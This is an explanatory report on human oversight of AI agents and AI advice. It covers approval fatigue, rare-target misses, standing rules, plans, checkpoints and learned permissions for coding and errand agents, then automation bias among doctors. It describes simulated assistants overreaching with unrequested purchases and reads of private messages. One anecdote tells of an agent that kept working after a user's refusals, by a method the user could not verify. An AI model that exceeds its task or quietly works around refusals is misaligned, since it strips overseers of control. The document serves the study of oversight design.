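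The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions (6.3% of 1%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (2.4% of 3%), so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so readers cannot tell from its figures how often either mode leads to serious harm.

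### Why people stop noticing

Two well-studied effects make it harder to approve actions carefully. The first is habituation, the decline in attention to a request or warning that a person sees many times. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment, cited by Wu and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues showed people the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain areas that process vision dropped as early as the second showing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance changed between showings. The second effect is that habits can carry over from one kind of request to another. Hossain and colleagues cite Böhme and Köpsell (2010), who found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles boilerplate they already know. A tester might therefore have started Anthropic's study with a habit of clicking "yes".

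The second effect is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage for forbidden objects. Cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

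Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other items about as well (Hedges' g of 0.13, indistinguishable from zero), but they required much more evidence before reporting a target (g of 1.80).

A simple model shows how this increases misses. Suppose the suspicion a request arouses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. A developer who refuses everything above 1 misses 16% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 16% of the harmless ones. If she raises her threshold to 2, she misses 50% and wrongly refuses about 2%, although she is no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

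The higher threshold makes sense if she wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Out of 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, her total mistakes fall from about 159 to about 28, but her misses rise from fewer than two to five. This is a bad trade if a miss destroys a database and a false alarm takes her a few seconds.

The pooled estimate is probably too high. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons reported enough data to include. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users of coding agents seldom get such clear feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller than in the laboratory. Their task is also different, since they read commands rather than search pictures.

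Some misses may come from lapses of attention instead. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Other misses may be slips of the hand, because people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times get quicker at giving that answer and sometimes give it before they have finished looking. Developers who repeatedly press Enter to approve an agent's actions may similarly approve one before they have finished reading it.

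Experiments on approving agents' actions fit this picture only roughly. In Yan's study, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each action in a simulated day of errands.

| | People | Share of requests they should have refused | Caught | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% | 6% |
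| Anthropic | 1,053 | one request per session | 13.6% | not reported |

The catch rate was by far the lowest where bad requests were rarest. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and screens, and between the first two, the catch rate was not lower where bad requests were rarer. Even within Yan's study, the content of a request made a large difference to whether people allowed it. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People may not have regarded the phone call as overreach, and counting it as a miss assumes that anything outside the task is unwelcome.

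### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues used their August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers to test whether those who review code carefully also review agents' actions carefully. Of the 202 who answered the question about code, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of what their agents wrote. Of these 105, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

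The survey asked about seven types of action. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for requests to read passwords and other secrets to 36% for access to the internet and connected tools. Wu and colleagues suggest that code review is easier because the reviewer has a finished text to go back to. To judge an action, the developer has to predict its effects before it happens, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what a change adds and removes) also looked more closely at four of the seven types of action.

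Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less care than others for six of the seven types. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with additional safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many actions approved in haste may never be checked later.

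Respondents described their own habits, and the survey did not observe whether those habits led to mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be sensible. The survey did not cover which actions people had already allowed through standing rules, and it cannot show whether the awareness or the habit came first. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, and the adjustment for usage may not fully account for this.

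Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners and asked 107 of them how they handle permission requests, offering answers drawn from their 18 interviews. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and many looked only at a particular part of the request, such as the file it named. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice their attention fading. One interviewee said that stopping to read defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

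People mostly consider sensible factors when deciding whether to approve an agent's action. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve an action that only reads, and more than 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or within a clearly limited scope. About 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 67% were less willing when the request did not fit the task. More than half (61.7%) would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action. One who kept backups still preferred to delete files personally, after asking the agent why it proposed deleting them.

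People may approve access that they say they would refuse. In the same survey, 58.9% said that they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. In Yan's simulation, 12 of the 34 people who approved each action let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require. The two groups differ, and the simulation did not expose anyone's real messages, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on survey answers to predict behaviour.

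The best argument for asking the user is that she knows what she wanted. Whether a request fits the task is the hardest thing for automatic checkers to judge, and two-thirds of these practitioners say it affects their decision. Approval uses that knowledge only when a request stands out enough to make the user stop and think. Of the respondents, 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, but a force-push in the middle of an ordinary clean-up may not look unexpected.

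Even a well-judged refusal may not achieve what the user intended. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way to do the task, for instance when it can finish without a file they refused to let it open. At other times they object to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean. In Claude Code, a user can add a comment such as "don't touch the live database" when she refuses a command. The agent receives the comment, but according to Anthropic's documentation, such instructions only influence what the agent tries to do. To make Claude Code itself block other commands, she has to write a rule.

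## Plans, standing rules and checkpoints in place of single approvals

A user can set one rule for a whole class of commands, approve a plan before the agent starts, or confirm its work at a few chosen points along the way. With each method, she makes fewer, larger decisions, which should reduce habituation but makes every decision matter more.

### Approving a plan before work begins

Suppose the kettle shop's manager tells the agent to deal with the twelve complaints about cracked lids. Approving every refund and reply separately would mean answering 24 prompts. The agent could instead show her a plan: refund $45 to each of the twelve customers, send each an apology, and email the other 300 people who bought the kettle. She can see from the plan that the refunds total $540, which no single prompt would show, and she can strike out the mass email before it is sent.

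Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Attention alone can't explain this gap, though users may read plans and click through prompts. If users reject only the plans that deserve it, at least 39% of plans deserve rejection. For attention to be the only difference, at least 39% of commands would also have to deserve rejection, but most commands are routine.

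Plans may be wrong more often, because an agent writes its plan when it has the least information about the task. Wu and colleagues found that developers step in when an agent misunderstands the task, chooses an unsuitable approach or changes more than they requested. A plan can reveal all of these problems, while a single command rarely does.

A user is also more likely to reject a plan that contains more decisions. Suppose she objects to 3% of an agent's decisions, whether she sees them one at a time or together. If a plan contains 16 decisions, the chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. She would then reject plans about 13 times as often as single commands without reading them any more carefully. She also loses little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

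The rejection rates therefore don't show that people catch a larger share of the errors in plans. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in plans, but Anthropic planted them only in permission prompts in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

An approved plan limits the agent only if the surrounding program compares later actions with it. The plan could then give an automatic checker an explicit statement of scope, which checkers most often lack, such as "these twelve orders, $45 each, no other customers". When Yang and colleagues added statements of this kind, Claude Code's checker missed far fewer out-of-scope actions. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. For example, the agent may learn that the ninth customer wants only a new lid after the manager has already approved her refund.

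### Standing rules by type of consequence

Rules for coding agents usually refer to commands, folders or tools, which mean little to people who don't write software. Yan's experiment tested rules about consequences instead. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence an assistant's actions might have: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or accessing private information. The program then applies each choice to every tool that has that consequence.

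In the shop, "allow" for sending would let the agent answer all twelve customers, and "never" for deleting would protect the order records. Spending is harder to set because "allow" permits mistaken refunds as well as correct ones, "never" blocks all refunds, and "ask" results in twelve prompts again.

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let some actions run and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began.

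| | Single approvals (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than single approvals (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjustment for the action and the order of presentation. Only the difference from single approvals remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but writing them took time, and the net saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people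 write the rules only once.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The group faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199, approving 133 and refusing 66. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out, 133 (90%) had a person's explicit approval.

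The automated reviewer had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so the failures in its group also happened because people approved them. A version that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

When asked, the rules group was more likely than either of the other groups to approve each of the seven overreaching actions. It approved reading private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% under single approvals. Selection could explain part of this difference, because people who had written "never" no longer saw those prompts. It can't explain all of it, because even counting the actions that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under single approvals.

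Fatigue is not an obvious explanation either, since the rules group answered about as many prompts as the automated-review group. Perhaps people who have just told an assistant to ask before spending money take its asking as a sign that the rule is working, and feel less need to refuse. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so this is a guess. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so they would not have noticed a problem from how in control they felt.

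The experiment had no real money or messages at stake. It also compared complete designs, which differed in more than who wrote the rules. The first recruits were assigned to groups at random, but all later ones joined the rules group. Among the first recruits alone, the gap between the rules group and the single-approval group was 25 points, although only 16 of those recruits had written rules.

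### Why a preference did not become a limit

Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle two example actions in each category. In 22 cases, a person answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but only 11 of these cases led to the matching rule. The preferences also weakened later. "Ask" rules prompted people 56 times about overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

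One reason to avoid a firm rule is that its category can be too broad. A rule on all spending would have covered the $35 airport ride that the user had requested, as well as the lounge pass and $12 travel insurance that she had not. A spending cap could not have blocked only the unrequested purchases, because the ride was the most expensive of the three. A rule such as "pay only for things I asked you to book" could have, but the program would need a model to judge what she had asked for, which is hard for automatic checkers.

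Breadth does not explain the choices about private data. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". They did not know what the assistant would request, and may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open. If everyone had chosen "never" for private data, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach, about as much as the automated-review group, instead of 40%.

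Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that left every decision until later. Developers often make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow almost any command. Some developers are more cautious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 56.1% wanted finer controls over what an agent may do or reach.

Yan proposes several changes to the design. Before the user chooses "ask", the screen could show typical actions that would need her approval and estimate how often they would come up. After several similar decisions, the program could suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. The user could also grant a single exception without rewriting the rule. For actions she can reverse, a short countdown could replace the prompt, and the action would go ahead unless she cancelled it. In the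 shop, a countdown would suit a refund that the payment service holds for an hour, but not an email.

Nobody has yet tested whether these changes would stop more overreach, but they fit what developers say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for agents with firm limits, visible activity or reversible actions.

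A "never" rule is stronger if a user cannot override it with one click. Anthropic lets organisations add their own rules to the list of actions that auto mode should never approve. A user who wants to carry out such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which gives her time to reconsider.

The program must also recognise the actions that a rule covers. Yan's experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to its category in advance. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 real tools by reading their names, descriptions and input formats. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

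### Placing checkpoints within a task

A checkpoint pauses the agent partway through a task so the user can confirm the work so far. The shop's manager might look at the first three refunds before the agent handles the other nine. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to be consulted at key milestones, and two wanted to be consulted only when something risky or unexpected happened.

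In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where such pauses save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Participants who found a wrong result usually reviewed the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

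The model calculates the expected time for this sequence. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint is after step j. The check itself always takes her some time. If the first error occurred at step m, she also spends time inspecting steps i + 1 to m, and the agent has to redo steps m to j. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first error falls at step m with probability p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). The program weights each possible delay by its probability and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest total expected time.

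Suppose the kettle job has 16 steps. A check takes the manager ten seconds, inspecting a step to find an error takes her three, and redoing a step takes the agent ten. At step 2, the agent misreads the returns policy, which spoils everything after it. If the manager checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If she checks after every fourth step, it redoes three steps in 30 seconds. The three additional checks take her 30 seconds, so the total saving is 90 seconds. If the error occurs at step 15, the agent redoes two steps either way. The additional checks still take 30 seconds and save only the 36 seconds she would have spent inspecting the first 12 steps.

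Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

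Every run in that comparison contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed for these agents, about a third of runs would have no errors, and checkpoints would only add time to those runs. The average time saved in practice would therefore be smaller.

The best number of checkpoints also depends on how reliable the agent is. In a 16-step simulation, the model put a checkpoint after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time. It clustered checkpoints around any less reliable steps. When all steps were equally reliable, careful placement was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right number. People did not always want that number, and many considered grocery shopping too trivial to check even though agents often got it wrong.

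The model counts only time, and it assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will notice the error. In the preliminary study, people missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. A more serious problem for the shop is that it can't redo a refund that has already reached the wrong customer, so a single check at the end would be useless, however reliable the agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs to the model and requiring a checkpoint before any high-stakes action. In the kettle job, the manager should check the list of refunds before the payment service sends any money, even if checking at another time would be faster.

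### Learning permissions from past approvals

A program can also try to predict what the user would say and ask her only when it is unsure. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people whether they would let an assistant share specific personal data with specific services. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. A language model then predicted their answers from their earlier decisions, some facts about them and the choices of similar people.

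The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where the predictor was most confident. But a program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time, because that share of the answers were "always". With no record of a person's decisions, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full record, it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had permanently refused.

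These figures cover only the "always" and "never" answers. They exclude one-time answers, which people gave to more than half of the requests on average, much as Yan's participants chose "ask". The predictor's accuracy therefore applies to requests for which people were willing to set a standing rule.

Past answers are also an imperfect guide to what a person should allow. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers would repeat the mistake and still count as accurate.

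*Hedwig* applies the same idea to coding. Its agent uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to estimate whether a new action needs her attention, taking into account features such as the size of the change and how much of the system it could affect. Depending on the estimate, the action runs silently, runs but appears in a summary, or waits for approval. For example, five approvals of changes to a minor file make later prompts about that file less likely, and three refusals on a more sensitive file make prompts about it more likely. The program enforces absolute prohibitions separately, so approvals cannot weaken them.

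Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 file changes, using invented developers and a language model as judge. For a cautious developer, the judge marked four changes as needing approval. Hedwig requested approval for all four and two others, while Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written into its instructions, requested it for only two. For a permissive developer, the judge marked no changes as needing approval, but Hedwig still requested it four times. The test is too small to establish which system is better.

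The main difficulty is that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. One developer they interviewed, who had three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." In the test, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer prompts if she had approved at least 90% of past actions. Claude Code's users exceed that rate on average, and Anthropic's testers approved more of the dangerous commands as sessions went on. A program that counts approvals could therefore give an agent the most freedom just after its user has stopped reading.

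Hedwig has partial safeguards. It records how carefully a developer reviews changes as well as what she approves, and she can revoke one learned permission without erasing the rest. A program could also follow Yan's suggestion and propose a rule for a person to confirm. After the shop's clerk has approved forty small refund requests that included photographs, the program might propose allowing all such refunds up to $50. The manager should check some of the forty before agreeing, because if the clerk approved them without opening the photographs, the rule would make the clerk's mistake permanent.

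## Reviewing advice and drafts in medicine

Medicine is the best-studied case of qualified professionals checking machine output. A clerk who approves refunds without opening the photographs may lack the time to look, or have little reason to care. Doctors have years of training and their mistakes can kill, yet in experiments they also accept wrong suggestions from machines.

Language-model output reaches doctors as advice or as drafts. Advice is a suggestion, such as a likely diagnosis, that a doctor weighs while making her own decision. A draft is complete text, such as a reply to a patient, that she edits and signs. Ignoring advice leaves her to decide as she would have without it, but if she sends a draft without reading it, the patient gets whatever the model wrote.

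### Automation bias in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

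| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI error rate above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the earlier break-even formula to the figures in the other two. The supposed system was wrong on 30% of the 40 images. At that error rate, very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of the images right, barely more than the system's 70%, and inexperienced ones would get about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

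The experiment predates current language models and used no real AI; the researchers supplied the suggestions themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. No radiologists read the images without suggestions, so the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

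A smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less often and for less time in these cases. The AI had suggested nothing false, but the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer.

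A tool can still be useful overall when radiologists defer to it in this way. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings per image. They also had 44% less reading to do. The detection rate already accounts for any cancers they missed because they trusted the AI. The laboratory experiments show, however, that radiologists are a weak safeguard when the AI is wrong.

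### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Language models give a diagnosis in fluent prose, which a doctor can't check by looking again at one part of an image. In two randomised trials, researchers planted errors in such advice. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

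Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group's other three cases came with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it scored about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. Some doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

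The course evidently did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that flawed advice can do so, since wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

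In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation's accuracy, which combined assessments from three other language models. Doctors with this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). Because both groups received the flawed advice, the trial shows that the extra information helps but not how much of the harm it removes. The ratings will also miss errors that the three other models share with ChatGPT.

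Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In a consultation, a doctor has to ask for facts that a written case presents all at once. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant under conditions closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model voiced the patients, drawing on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed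 the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

The doctors' lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct 47.8% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

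The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations, which gave the researchers a baseline that most experiments on automation bias lack. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis their first choice 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. About 70% of the matching errors among doctors who saw the suggestion would therefore probably have occurred without it. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to settle the question.

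One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it also had no reference works or search engines, which they would have in an ordinary surgery. An earlier trial found no clear benefit, which may be partly because all its doctors had their usual resources. In that trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let half of 50 American doctors use GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without.

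GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that was much better than they were. The meta-analyses show a similar shortfall. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors asked GPT-4 poor questions and others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation. The second would be a case of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. Anchoring on the machine's answer instead produces automation bias.

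### Why outcomes may not correct the mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI system is wrong when they see what happens to their patients. In the study, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

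The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

Because the doctors followed the labels, their results appeared to confirm them. A typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 recover. She treated only 17 of the other 30 and saw about 14 recover. The difference of five recoveries came entirely from her treatment decisions, but it looks like proof that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. She also left only three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug.

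Doctors who thought well of AI did not follow the labels significantly more than other doctors. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, but the doctors again generally trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

Following the label at the start was reasonable because the doctors had nothing else to go on. A real patient comes with test results and a history that might contradict a wrong label. Vinas and colleagues also included no group with unlabelled patients or with labels from a human expert, so the results may reflect the effect of labels more than the effect of AI.

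Hospitals have nevertheless used a poor system for years without their doctors exposing it. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program (not a language model) that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily work out either figure.

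### Experience and forming an opinion first

In the mammography experiment, experience reduced automation bias without removing it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found that experience protected more strongly against this bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points away from it. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with sensible estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones.

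The senior trainees seem to have recognised the bad estimates, since their median confidence in them was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors. But the estimates were far off, and the trainees had written descriptions of the images to work from. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had to interpret the images themselves. Expertise probably protects best when the case contains clear evidence against the machine's answer and the expert knows how to read it.

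Even an expert may not use that evidence if she sees the AI's answer first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in doctors. Their deference was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

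This favours asking the doctor to commit to an answer before she sees the advice. She then spends as long as she would have without the tool, plus the time it takes to compare the two answers. A hospital that bought the tool to reduce errors might accept this, but the procedure would defeat the purpose of a tool bought to save time. Deciding first also makes it easier for her to anchor on her own mistake. A hospital could save some of the time by reserving the procedure for cases where an error would do the most harm, or reduce the anchoring by sending cases where she and the tool disagree to another doctor, as in the confirmation tree.

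Deciding first would also give doctors regular practice at working unaided, which they may need. After four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, 19 experienced doctors there still performed some procedures without it. Sánchez reports that they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The mix of patients may have changed over those six months, and nobody has shown that the decline lasts. If the decline is real, doctors who rely on a tool gradually become less able to check it.

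### Drafted replies: time saved, text changed and errors caught

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. Most of the research examines whether this saves time and how much clinicians change the drafts. Less of it examines the separate question of whether clinicians catch the errors in them.

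*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The drafts shortened patients' wait for a reply by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps to handle a message. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so most of the drafts could only give staff more to read.

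*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, several of which measured how long clinicians in real clinics spent working on messages, rather than how long passed before a reply was sent. In a pilot with 162 clinicians, Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time spent reading messages or writing replies, although the clinicians reported less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafting, also describes time savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the burden had eased. Starting from a draft may take less effort than starting from a blank page, even if it saves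 no time.

Clinicians do change the drafts. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also summarise, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. But a doctor may delete a paragraph because it is too long, or soften a sentence, and still leave a wrong dose in place, so the figure does not show that they checked the drafts carefully.
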